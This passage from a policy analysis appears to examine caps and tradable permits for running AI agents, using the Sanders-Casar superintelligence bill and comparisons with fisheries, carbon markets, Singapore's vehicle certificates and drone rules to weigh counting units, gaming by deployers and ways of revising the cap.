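A government can also require a licence without limiting how many it issues, as it does for drivers. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create such a system for advanced AI. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

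Once the agency had approved a model, deployers could run a thousand instances of it or ten million. Licensing therefore works much better against harms that depend on what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, than against harms that depend on scale, such as crowding.

The main difficulty is deciding which models to refuse. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban any system with one of six traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors have said today's models can do this, so the ban would cover AI that companies already use. The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes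 too far. A cap on the number of agents would not require officials to judge capability, but it would treat harmless and dangerous agents alike.

### The cost of lost output

In the hypothetical country, the 200,000 agents that don't run would have earned an average of about 1 dollar a day each, a loss of only 73 million dollars a year. But the loss would grow with demand. If deployers later wanted to run 10 million agents, and the 9 million without permits would have earned 10 dollars a day each, the same cap would cost about 33 billion dollars a year. That figure excludes any benefit to customers and any discoveries by the agents. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* makes a similar argument about investment in AI, which it compares to the investments in railroads, factories and computers that made the United States rich.

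Supporters of a cap can reply that the government could raise it as supervision improved, and that society gains by giving up output that does more harm than it is worth. This reply succeeds only if the government can show that the agents it excludes would do that much harm.

If the purpose is to protect workers, opponents can also suggest letting the agents work and sharing the proceeds. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare several ways to do this, including cash payments, a state investment fund and giving every citizen shares in companies. A common worry about cash payments is that people whose labour has lost its value could do little if the state stopped paying, because they would have no labour to withhold. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly. They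 also describe an extreme alternative in which each citizen owns some of the machines and can switch them off, much as workers can strike.

### Rivalry between countries

If one country caps its agents and another doesn't, companies in the second can offer more services and improve their products faster. The military disadvantage could be worse. Agents can look for security flaws in software, and a foreign attacker would not need permits to run them. Exempting the armed forces would only partly help, because they depend on civilian industry and research. A rival that started with 1 million agents and doubled the number every year would have 8 million after three years. If agents also sped up AI research, the country with the cap might never catch up.

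Supporters answer that countries should agree on limits. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against the development of superintelligence elsewhere. Within one country, a common rule can help companies that would like to slow down but fear losing business to each other. Cappelletti reports that some AI industry leaders have urged Congress to impose guardrails.

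Different countries could choose different tools. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) studies governments that respond to each other's pollution policies and face independent uncertainties. Each should still choose between a price and a limit by comparing how steeply its own benefits and costs change. But a government that considers only its own benefits will do too little about harm that crosses borders. The rivalry objection is therefore weakest for local problems such as crowded courts, where a country benefits from its own rules whatever others do, and strongest for dangers that agents anywhere could create.

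### The state's power over who may use AI

People use AI to write, do research and run businesses, so control over permits would give a government power over much of public life. Officials could delay permits for a newspaper investigating them or for an opposition party's campaign. Enforcement would also give the state access to private computers. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would give the head of a new agency complete access to AI companies' infrastructure and the authority to define "advanced" AI. Even people who trust the government that creates such powers may not trust the next one. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, The Steady State and Cash (2026) are troubled by President Trump's apparent belief that he alone should govern AI.

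One reply is that a few companies already hold much of this power, because they decide how much each customer may run. Another is that tradable permits give officials less discretion than licences do. If the law lets anyone buy a permit on the market, a newspaper does not have to tell the government what its agents are for.

A market would still exclude people who could not afford a permit. Most people who wanted an agent could buy a permit at 2 dollars a day, but at the 150 dollars a day needed to save the clerk's job, a permit for one agent would cost nearly 55,000 dollars a year.

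## Defining what counts as one running agent

A permit system needs a rule for what one permit covers. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, a householder's agent starts seventeen copies of itself. With permits at 2 dollars a day, the householder would owe 2 dollars a day if the law counted one agent and 36 dollars if it counted eighteen. The bill could be larger with today's software, since the model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

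Regulators could count software processes, sessions, agents with a named owner, hours of chip time or amounts of output. Deployers will arrange their software to need as few permits as possible, so a good unit is one that somebody can observe and whose count deployers can't lower while their agents do the same work.

### Software processes

A process is a program that a computer's operating system is running. Whoever operates a server can list its processes at any moment. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes existing software that checks a process and issues it a short-lived certificate. The certificate proves which process is running but doesn't guarantee what it will do next.

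The number of processes is a poor measure of the number of agents. Serving software handles agents in batches, so if permits were issued per process, a deployer could run 1,000 agents in one process and buy one permit. One agent can also involve many processes, because a large model is spread over several chips and often has a process on each. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) notes that successive steps of one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California.

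### Sessions with their own memory

Counting sessions comes closest to the ordinary idea of an agent instance. The serving software has to keep each session's memory separate, so the company that runs the chips can count sessions wherever the computation happens, but an observer outside the data centre can't.

The definition needs a rule for services that switch between a quick model and a slower one during a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin, who ask which parts of these systems might be minds, lean towards counting each model as a separate individual. The philosopher David Chalmers counts the whole conversation as one "thread". Chalmers' answer suits a permit system better because only one model runs at a time.

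Deployers could save permits by merging sessions. An insurance company might handle ten customers' claims in one session instead of opening ten. This has practical limits, since a longer working memory takes more computation and the agent may mix up the customers or reveal one's details to another. An easier way to save permits is to run jobs one after another. If each of the householder's eighteen agents needed ten minutes, a single agent could do all the work in three hours with one permit.

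The largest gap in a cap on running agents is that it doesn't count paused ones. When an agent has to wait for a person's approval, its deployer can save its memory to disk, close the session and use the permit for another agent. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) describes experiments in which the agent reloaded its identity from a file in each of 32 separate conversations, which shows how little a new session needs. If agents spent three quarters of their time waiting, 4 million could share 1 million permits.

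The government could require permits for waiting agents too, but then it would count many that do almost nothing. Cloudflare, for example, limits each agent to 30 seconds of computing per request, not counting the work of any model it calls. As a compromise, the government could count an agent's session as running until it has been idle for, say, ten minutes. Agents could still take turns using a permit, but not during short waits. Nobody needs to supervise a paused agent, so taking turns does little harm if the cap exists because supervisors are scarce.

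### Agents with a named owner

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might give an AI agent. "Thin" identity connects each action to the person responsible for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals, so that a court could penalise the agent itself.

They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. But if each twin is happy whenever either of them succeeds, Anna can accept the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one. Copies of an AI agent could be in either position.

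Thin identity shows who should hold the permits but not how many they need, since all eighteen agents in the story answer to the same householder. Thick identity would give a number, but it depends on the agents' goals, which an inspector can't see. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and an agent may change gradually as its developer replaces its weights and instructions. A deployer would also have a strong incentive to claim that its thousand instances share one goal and need only one permit.

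Arbel and colleagues try to avoid these difficulties with the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. The company would need to use its digital certificate for every legal act. The AI systems in charge would share control only with others that had the same goals, because systems with different goals might waste the company's money. Over time, companies that chose badly would fail, and each survivor would behave like a single agent. This could help a court decide whom to hold liable, but it wouldn't help with a cap, because one A-corp could run any number of instances.

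Few organisations keep the records needed to count agents by identity. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9 percent treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared access keys. A named owner is still useful as the permit holder, since somebody has to answer for a breach.

### Chip-hours and output

Chip-hours are easy to measure, and cloud companies already charge for them. Deployers cannot reduce their chip-hours by merging or splitting agents unless doing so frees a chip. But a limit on chip-hours does not stop deployers from fitting more agents on each chip, and in the June benchmark an hour on a GB300 supported 41 times as many agents as an hour on an H200. The regulator would also have to separate chip-hours used for running agents from those used for training and other work.

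Output is the unit closest to what agents do. AI companies count it in tokens to bill their customers, and the total is the same for 1,000 agents as for 500 that are twice as fast. But deployers could lower their token count without reducing the work done. Developers decide how to divide text into tokens, so a model with longer tokens needs fewer for the same page. An agent can also use hardly any tokens to write a short program that processes 10,000 insurance claims. Counting finished tasks would avoid both problems, but tasks have no standard size, and a deployer could call ten claims one task.

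### From a server to a number of agents

A regulator who knows only what hardware a company has can estimate the number of agents by dividing a server's total output by the average speed of one agent. A server that produces 20,000 tokens a second runs 1,000 agents if each averages 20 tokens a second. That speed is realistic, since DeepSeek's own service averaged 20 to 22 tokens a second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

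If engineers double the server's output to 40,000 tokens a second, the server can run 2,000 agents at the old speed or 1,000 at twice that speed. The table compares the units for a server with eight chips, one process per chip and one owner.

| Unit | Before | 2,000 agents at the old speed | 1,000 agents at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Sessions | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
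| Named owners | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip-hours per day | 192 | 192 | 192 |
| Tokens per day | 1.7 billion | 3.5 billion | 3.5 billion |

Only the token count rises in both cases. A count of sessions registers extra agents but misses extra speed.

An official conversion rate could be badly out of date within a year, because output can double without any new chips. According to TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026), better software doubled the output per chip at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. *NVIDIA Sets New MLPerf Inference Records* reports a larger gain for GB300 systems running the model DeepSeek R1, from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens a second per chip between two versions of an industry benchmark.

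In practice, running agents faster reduces the server's total output. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison* reports that an H200 produces 2,532 tokens a second when each user receives 23, but only 1,942 when each receives 34. A server with eight of these chips could therefore run about 880 agents at the lower speed or 460 at the higher one. If total output had stayed the same, it could have run about 600 of the faster agents.

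Permits would still make the faster agents attractive. To match the text output of the 880 slow agents, a deployer needs 596 fast ones, about a third fewer, and some extra hardware. At SemiAnalysis' prices of 13 cents per million tokens for the slow agents and 17 cents for the fast ones, the daily cost of computing rises from 228 to 298 dollars, while the daily cost of permits falls from 1,760 to 1,192 dollars. The deployer saves about 500 dollars a day, provided the work divides as easily among fewer agents.

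The conversion from chips to agents also depends on the model and the task. These figures imply 110 agents per H200 at the lower speed, while the June benchmark, which used a newer model and long coding sessions, found 1.4. A regulator who knew the number of chips but not their use could misjudge the number of agents by a factor of almost 80.

### Canada's limit on salmon boats

Fisheries regulators have long counted equipment while its owners improved it. In 1969 the Canadian government limited the number of boats that could fish commercially for salmon in British Columbia, to raise fishers' earnings and make the salmon easier to manage. It issued 5,870 Class A licences, according to NiCHE's *Troubling the License* (2020), to boats that had landed at least 10,000 pounds of pink or chum salmon in 1967 or 1968. Less productive boats received Class B licences, which ended when the boat retired.

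In British Columbia's salmon fishery, an owner could at first replace a small boat with a larger one under the same licence. Hayward (1981) reports in *The B.C. Salmon Fishery* that owners replaced boats totalling 186 tons with boats totalling 596 tons. In June 1970 the government stopped this by tying each licence to the tonnage of the original boat.

Owners then bought the licences of several small boats and combined their tonnage to license one large boat, a practice known as pyramiding. The licensed tonnage stayed the same, but much of it moved to seiners, which surround whole schools of fish with a net and catch more for their size. Between 1968 and 1977, the number of seiners rose from 397 to 514, while the number of boats using gillnets, which fish swim into, fell from 3,760 to 2,832. More boats of every type also carried a second kind of fishing gear.

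The licences encouraged this. By late 1973 they cost 4,000 to 5,000 dollars per ton, and owners who had paid that much needed better equipment to earn it back. Other owners then had to improve their equipment too or lose their share of the fish.

The fleet's market value rose from 73.8 million dollars in 1968 to 273 million in 1977. Much of the increase came from the price of licences, and by one estimate real capital grew 49 percent. Hayward also cites a finding that the fleet's capital grew by 3.7 percent a year after 1969, down from 5.7 percent before. The limit may have slowed investment, but it did not stop it. Hayward attributes this failure to the assumption that the number of boats determines how heavily people fish, rather than to any loophole in the rules.

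British Columbia is only one case, but Boyce (2004) points to considerable evidence that when regulators restrict one input, fishers use more of others. Boats also vary too much for a count of them to measure how much they can catch. Saving Seafood (2019) reports that the number of fishing vessels worldwide rose from 1.7 million to 3.7 million between 1950 and 2015, while their combined engine power rose from 25 to 145 gigawatts. Average power per vessel rose 2.7-fold, partly because many boats got an engine for the first time.

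### How fast effort creep works

Some improvements to fishing boats are hard to see from the dock. *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (Hoyle, 2024) describes Australian prawn trawlers whose fishing power rose by 4 percent with satellite navigation alone. With a plotter, which draws the boat's position on a chart, the gain was 7 percent in the first year and 12 percent by the third, as the crew learned to use it.

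Palomares and Pauly (2019) reviewed 51 estimates of the yearly rise in fishing power. Most were between 2 and 4 percent, as Hoyle reports, and longer studies tended to find lower rates. Palomares and Pauly summarise the pattern with a formula, in which T is the length of the study in years:

yearly increase in percent = 13.8 × T^(−0.511)

This gives about 4.3 percent for a ten-year study and 1.3 percent for a hundred-year one. They explain that researchers often study a fishery just after an important new technology arrives. Hoyle thinks the long-term figure is probably too low, because long studies tend to miss equipment added to existing boats and knowledge that crews build up. SeafoodSource's *Study technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years pressuring stocks* gives the review's average as 2 percent. At that rate, ten boats can catch as much after 35 years as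 twenty could at the start.

Agents could improve much faster than fishing fleets. If each agent's output grows by 50 percent a year, a fixed number of agents will do about 3.4 times as much work after three years (1.5³). A fishing fleet improving by 2 percent a year would take about 61 years to match that increase.

In *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, Scherrer and Galbraith (2020) show that a regulator can set a limit on fishing effort by dividing the intended pressure on the fish by the current efficiency of the boats. The same correction for agents would reduce 1 million permits to about 296,000 after three years. Every permit holder would lose permits at the same rate, including a small company whose agents were no faster than before.

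A government could instead try to prevent improvements. Hoyle cites a study of the Dutch herring fishery that found almost no innovation for more than 300 years, because the law prohibited it. A ban on better AI software would be far harder to enforce, and it would give up the cost savings from better software.

### Weighted units

Under a weighted unit, a faster or more capable agent needs more permits. If one permit covers 20 tokens a second, an agent that averages 40 needs two. A server that produces 40,000 tokens a second then needs 2,000 permits, whether it runs 2,000 slow agents or 1,000 fast ones. The cap therefore limits total output, with 1 million permits allowing 20 million tokens a second across the country.

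Weighting agents by speed doesn't account for increases in the useful work they do per token. Suppose the yearly growth of 50 percent consists of a 20 percent gain in speed and a 25 percent gain in useful work per token. After three years, the country's agents would do 1.25³, or about 1.95, times as much work under the same cap, compared with 3.4 times without speed weighting. To remove the remaining growth, the weights would have to measure capability.

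Climate policy has a well-established system of weights for comparing greenhouse gases. Regulators convert each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations scientific body, assesses the evidence for the weights, and governments agree on which to use. Even this system requires choosing a period, because a tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century but about 80 over twenty years. The estimate for a century also rose from 21 in 1995 to 28 in 2013.

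Agents are harder to measure than greenhouse gases because an agent's output depends on its instructions, tools and task, and the deployer can change all of these after the regulator has measured it. A tonne of methane causes the same warming whoever releases it, and a factory owner can't change that.

H100-equivalents, which express a chip's processing power as a multiple of an H100's, have a different weakness, because chips with the same weight can produce tokens at very different rates. The H200 has a weight of 1, the same as the H100. For DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens a second for each user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports that the H200 produces 982 tokens a second, while its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74.2 for the H100. Memory explains part of this thirteenfold difference, since the model takes up about 670 gigabytes and a server with eight H100s holds only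 640. SemiAnalysis also tested fewer configurations of the H100, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

The weights can be even less accurate at higher speeds. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* reports that GB200 chips deliver up to 55 times the H100's performance at 75 tokens a second per user, although they have only about two and a half times its processing power.

Deployers could exploit such errors by choosing chips with low official weights. The H20, NVIDIA's chip for the Chinese market, has 15 percent of the H100's processing power at the precision often used for inference, so a server with eight of them would count as 1.2 H100-equivalents. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) measured 5,700 output tokens a second from such a server, enough for 285 agents at 20 tokens a second. That is about 240 agents per H100-equivalent, compared with 110 for the H200. The two tests used different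 settings, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but deployers would clearly have reason to look for such chips.

### Who would set the weights

A public testing agency could give every new model a fixed set of tasks and compare it with a reference agent from the year the cap began. If the new agent finished three times as many tasks in an hour, it would need three permits. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

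Developers usually want their models to score well on tests, but here they would want low scores and could submit a version that worked slowly or gave up early. Deployers could add better tools after the test. Even without cheating, some agents would get a low weight because they were poor at the agency's tasks, though they were excellent at the work deployers bought them for.

Trading would make these mistakes worse. Suppose a new agent does the work of four old ones but officially counts as only two. Deployers would double their output with the same permits by replacing every two old agents with one new one. If everyone did this, 1 million permits would cover 500,000 new agents doing the work of 2 million old ones. Pyramiding had the same effect, because a ton of licence was worth more on a seiner than on a small boat.

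Rounding also gives deployers a way to game the count. If each agent running below 30 tokens a second needed one permit, deployers would run their agents at 29 and get 45 percent more output per permit than at 20. Giving each agent a weight that rises smoothly with its speed avoids this.

The agency would also face political pressure, since each change in the weights would raise costs for some companies and lower them for others. Speed is harder to dispute than capability because the serving software records it automatically. Speed also matters more if the cap is meant to keep humans able to supervise the agents. For that purpose, the most practical unit is a session with a set average speed, such as 20 tokens a second, and faster sessions should need proportionally more permits.

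## Setting the number of permits and changing it over time

After defining what one permit covers, a government has to decide how many to issue. Fishery managers estimate how much fishing a stock can withstand, while emissions regulators start from past emissions and lower the cap towards a target. Governments lack the data to do either for agents. The first number would probably be wrong, so the government would need a way to correct it.

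### How fishery managers set a catch limit

A total allowed catch is the most fish that all boats together may land from a stock in a year. Biologists estimate the size of the stock from landing records, survey trawls and the ages of sampled fish. Managers then set the limit at about as much as the remaining fish can replace.

In a standard model, a fish stock of B tonnes grows by r × B × (1 − B/K) tonnes a year, where K is the largest stock the sea can support and r is the growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. If r is 0.4 and K is 100,000 tonnes, the stock grows fastest at 50,000 tonnes, adding 10,000 tonnes a year. Managers can keep it at that size by allowing a yearly catch of 10,000 tonnes, or 20 percent of the stock. If the estimated stock drops to 40,000 tonnes, a 20 percent catch is 8,000 tonnes. That is less than the 9,600 tonnes the stock grows by, so it starts to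 recover.

Overestimating a fish stock can ruin a fishery. In the 1980s Canadian scientists overestimated the cod stock off Newfoundland, partly because they relied on the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Effort creep and the cod's habit of gathering in dense groups kept those rates high while the stock shrank. The government closed the fishery in 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work, and did not lift the moratorium until 2024.

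### What could replace the stock estimate

The scarce resource is the capacity of people and institutions to cope with agents. The agents themselves have no natural growth rate for a regulator to preserve. If the cap is meant to keep agents supervised, the capacity is the number of trained supervisors multiplied by the number of agents each can watch. In the hypothetical country, that is 20,000 × 50, or 1 million agents.

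Both figures would be uncertain. If there are 18,000 to 22,000 supervisors and each can watch 40 to 60 agents, the right cap could be anywhere from 720,000 to 1.32 million. A cap at the top of that range would have no effect, because only 1.2 million agents would run without one. Fishery managers often allow for uncertainty by setting the catch limit below their best estimate of the sustainable catch, and a regulator of agents could do the same.

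The regulator could narrow the range by planting mistakes in agents' work, giving supervisors different numbers of agents to watch, and finding the number at which supervisors start to miss too many mistakes. It would have to repeat the tests as agents became faster or worked on harder tasks.

Accident reports would be a less reliable guide. Overloaded supervisors notice fewer mistakes, so reported accidents could fall while real ones rose. Trawlers' catch rates misled Canada's scientists in much the same way. Counting chips shows how many agents could run, but not how many agents people can cope with.

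### Past emissions and a target

Emissions regulators usually choose a reference year and a target. The European Union aims to cut emissions from the plants and airlines in its carbon market to 62 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, by lowering the cap every year. Regulators can base such targets on climate science, which relates total emissions to warming.

A government could treat agents the same way by counting them in a reference year and aiming for, say, a sixth fewer, which would reduce 1.2 million to 1 million. But there is no equivalent of climate science to base that figure on. The reference count would also go out of date quickly. If the number of agents that deployers wanted to run grew by half every year, a year-old count would be a third too low.

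### Europe's surplus of permits, 2005 to 2007

The EU opened its carbon market in 2005 without reliable records of what each plant emitted. Governments relied heavily on companies' own figures and on forecasts of economic growth. Companies had reason to exaggerate, because they received nearly all their allowances free. Governments issued about 2.1 billion allowances a year, but plants emitted only about 2 billion tonnes in 2005.

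The surplus became public in spring 2006, when governments released the first verified emissions data. Within weeks the price of an allowance fell from about 30 euros to less than 15. By the end of 2007 it was a few cents, because companies could not keep their allowances for the next trading phase, which began in 2008. Allowances for the new phase were selling for more than 20 euros at the time.

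Part of the first phase's surplus came from companies cutting their emissions. The price was high for over a year, and economists estimate that companies cut emissions by roughly 2 to 5 percent in response.

A cap on agents could fail in the same way. If the government believed that deployers wanted to run 1.2 million agents when the true number was 950,000, its 1 million permits would be worthless. The government could lower this risk by making deployers report, for a year before the cap begins, how many agents they run.

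### The Market Stability Reserve

Europe had another surplus after the financial crisis of 2008, when factories produced less but governments issued as many allowances as planned. By 2013 companies held about 2.1 billion spare allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price was around 5 euros.

In 2019 the EU started the Market Stability Reserve, which adjusts the supply by formula. Each year the European Commission publishes the number of spare allowances. Under rules from 2023, its next step depends on that number:

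- Above about 1.1 billion, the Commission withholds 24 percent of the number from auctions over the following year and puts those allowances in the reserve.
- Between 833 million and 1.1 billion, it withholds only the excess over 833 million.
- Below 400 million, it releases 100 million allowances from the reserve.

Companies held about 1.15 billion spare allowances at the end of 2024, so the Commission withheld about 276 million. The EU also cancels the excess when the reserve exceeds a set level. The first cancellation, in 2023, removed about 2.5 billion allowances, equal to nearly two years' emissions.

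The number of spare allowances fell by almost half between 2013 and 2024, and the average price in 2022 and 2023 was above 80 euros. The reserve probably explains only part of the rise in price, because the EU also adopted a stricter target for 2030. The reserve also reacts slowly, since a surplus in December doesn't affect auctions until the following September.

Companies' expectations can even make the formula raise total emissions instead of lowering them. If companies learn that they will need fewer allowances in ten years, they have less reason to save them, so they use more now. The number of spare allowances then falls, so the Commission withholds and cancels fewer.

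Under a cap on running agents, deployers could build up such a stockpile only if they could save permits. The regulator could instead look at how many permits deployers leave unused at the busiest hour of the week. If 100,000 of the 1 million were always unused at that hour, the regulator could withdraw some of them.

### Price floors and ceilings

A regulator can also respond to the price. Suppose the daily price of a permit in the hypothetical country is

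P = 12 − 10N

where P is in dollars and N is the number of permits in millions. With 1 million permits the price is 2 dollars, and with 1.2 million it is zero. The line is an approximation, because a few agents are worth far more than 12 dollars a day.

If demand grows by half, deployers want 50 percent more agents at every price, and the formula becomes P = 12 − 10N/1.5. With 1 million permits, the price rises to 5.33 dollars per permit. Under a price ceiling of 4 dollars, the government sells extra permits to anyone who will pay 4 dollars. Deployers then want 1.2 million permits in total, so the government sells 200,000 more.

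A price floor reduces the number of permits when demand is low. If demand turns out to be 20 percent lower than expected and the government issues 1 million permits, their price falls to zero. With a floor of 1 dollar, the government refuses to sell permits for less, and deployers buy only 880,000. This is simple if the government auctions short-term permits, but if it has already given permits away, it has to buy some back.

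| Demand | Agents without a cap | Price of 1 million permits | Agents with a floor of 1 dollar and a ceiling of 4 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent lower | 960,000 | 0 | 880,000 |
| As expected | 1.2 million | 2 dollars | 1 million |
| Half as much again | 1.8 million | 5.33 dollars | 1.2 million |
| Doubled | 2.4 million | 7 dollars | 1.6 million |

California's carbon market has both a price floor and a price ceiling. In 2025 the state would not auction allowances for less than about 26 dollars each, and the ceiling was about 95 dollars.

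Once the price reaches the ceiling, the cap works like a tax of 4 dollars a day. This is a poor fit for supervision, because the 200,000 extra agents would need 4,000 supervisors the country does not have. Li found that capacity for running agents was growing 4.6-fold a year. If demand grew that much, the government would sell almost 2.7 million extra permits at the ceiling price. It could instead limit the number of extra permits it sells. If the limit were 100,000 and demand grew by half, the price would rise to 4.67 dollars and 1.1 million agents would run.

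### Saving permits for later

Most carbon markets let companies keep unused allowances for later years, which economists call banking. Banking does little harm to the climate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whether a plant emits it this year or next. It also keeps prices steadier. European companies could save their surplus after 2008, so the price fell only to a few euros, not to a few cents.

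Banking would let deployers run fewer agents now and more later under the same cap. Suppose they know that demand will grow by half next year, and the law lets them save each day's permit for the same day a year later. They save permits as long as next year's price is higher than this year's. The two prices become equal at 4 dollars, with 800,000 agents running this year and 1.2 million next year.

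Deployers gain about $330,000 a day from this, because the permits move to a year in which agents are worth more. But with the supervision figures used earlier to compare a cap with a tax, the extra 200,000 agents do $1.2 million of harm a day in the second year. Running fewer agents in the first year prevents at most $50,000 of harm a day, since supervisors could have watched nearly all of them anyway, and supervisors can't save their unused attention for the second year.

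Banking unused permits for later use would suit a cap on agents better if the cap were meant to limit something that builds up over time, such as carbon emissions. A government could also allow limited banking. European fishery rules, for example, let countries carry over up to 10 percent of many catch quotas to the next year.

### Singapore's limit on vehicles

Singapore has capped the number of vehicles on its roads since 1990, according to *Measures to contain private car growth in selected places* (2019), by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Research Office. Vehicle owners need a ten-year certificate of entitlement, which the government sells at auction, according to the World Economic Forum's *Singapore is capping the number of new cars on its roads* (2017). Like a cap on agents, the system limits how many vehicles there are at one time, not how much each one is used.

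The government first chooses how fast the number of vehicles may grow. It once based this rate on the expansion of the road network, according to CarBuyer's *New annual vehicle growth rate for Singapore in 2018*. The rate was 1.5 percent a year in 2009 and 0.25 percent from 2015. Since February 2018 it has been zero for cars and motorcycles, while the number of goods vehicles and buses may still grow by 0.25 percent a year. Both rates apply until 31 January 2028.

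The Land Transport Authority (LTA) then calculates the number of new certificates every quarter. LTA's *Monthly COE Quota for May 2026 to July 2026* (2026) shows how it arrived at 19,052 for those three months:

| Part of the quota | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Growth in goods vehicles and buses | 95 |
| Replacements for vehicles taken off the road | 16,729 |
| Adjustments, including extra certificates | 2,228 |

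The replacements equal a quarter of the previous year's departures, excluding some that the LTA had already counted. Averaging over a year keeps the quota from jumping when many certificates expire at once. The growth rate matters much less in the short run, since restoring 0.25 percent growth for cars and motorcycles would add only about 500 certificates a quarter to the 19,052. In *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Transport*, Lam also expected the cut in growth to zero to have little effect on the quota.

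The supply has since changed little, with 19,298 certificates for November 2026 to January 2027 (CNA, *COE quota for November to January increases by more than 1%*, 2026). On 18 November 2026, a certificate for a smaller car cost S$130,100, down from a record S$139,001 at the previous auction (CNA, *COE premiums close mostly lower in latest bidding exercise*, 2026). That is about S$36 a day over the certificate's ten years. The price for larger cars was S$125,600 (Hamzah, *Most COE prices fall*, 2026). Singapore has no price ceiling that would release more certificates automatically.

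The government can still add certificates. In 2024 it announced up to about 20,000 extra certificates over several years, equal to roughly 2 percent of the country's 963,391 vehicles. LTA's *Injection of Additional COE Quota with Reduced Usage & ERP 2.0 Transition* (2024) notes that total vehicle mileage fell by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2023. In *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Chee Hong Tat to Parliamentary Questions*, Chee explained that Singapore aims to avoid congestion by charging for road use as well as limiting ownership. A regulator of agents could similarly raise the cap if each agent began to need less supervision.

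High prices also change how people use cars. Tabla's *High Costs Push Private Car Population to Lowest Since 2019* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the number of private cars had fallen to 516,237, the lowest since 2019, while the number of rental cars had reached a record 97,567. People who need a car only occasionally can share one certificate by renting, much as several agents could take turns using one permit.

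### Drone limits for each operator

The United States may soon limit how many drones each operator can fly, but not the national total. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. An operator with an ordinary permit could have up to 100 active drones for deliveries, 25 for surveying and one for recreation, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). For farming, DLA Piper gives a limit of 10, but Pillsbury, another law firm, gives 25.

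Businesses that want a larger fleet would need a certificate. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains that the agency would review their plans more thoroughly, supervise them more closely and require a system for managing safety. For most commercial uses, businesses could therefore exceed the limit if they accepted stricter oversight.

These numbers could still change. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and its contents were not public that month (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for publication (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

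A ceiling for each operator is easier to set than a national total, because the regulator needs to know only how many agents one operator can manage safely, not how many the whole country can handle. The ceiling also limits the damage one operator's mistake can do.

A ceiling on each operator still lets the total grow with the number of operators, as do the quotas that AI companies set for each customer. Suppose 1,200 companies in the hypothetical country run 1,000 agents each. A ceiling of 800 per company would reduce the total from 1.2 million to 960,000, but 300 new companies with 800 agents each would bring it back to 1.2 million. Some of the new companies might be subsidiaries that existing companies set up to avoid the ceiling, so the regulator would have to count companies with the same owner as one.

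A separate cap for each deployer is enough where deployers supervise their own agents, but not where all agents depend on the same public investigators.

### Rules for revising the cap

A government could publish the cap for several years ahead, as the EU does for emissions. Plan A's limit of fourfold growth a year is one such schedule. Deployers would know how many permits to expect, but the government couldn't foresee a sudden improvement in agents when it set the schedule.

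With a formula, the regulator could recalculate the cap every quarter from the number of supervisors and the latest tests of how many agents each can watch. If agents became 25 percent faster and each supervisor could watch only 40 instead of 50, the cap would fall from 1 million to 800,000.

Such a large cut would disrupt companies that rely on agents. Several European fishery plans have limited changes in the catch to 15 or 20 percent a year for this reason. With a limit of 10 percent a quarter, the regulator could reduce the cap by 34 percent in a year, just enough to offset a 50 percent rise in agents' speed. But if agents sped up all at once, too many would run for most of that year. The law could let the regulator make larger cuts in an emergency.

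Whoever applies the rules will also face political pressure. European fisheries ministers have often set catch limits above the level that scientists advised, because fishers feel a cut immediately and the benefit comes later. Deployers would likewise press for a higher cap. An independent body could publish its own estimate before each decision, and the law could require ministers to give reasons for exceeding it.

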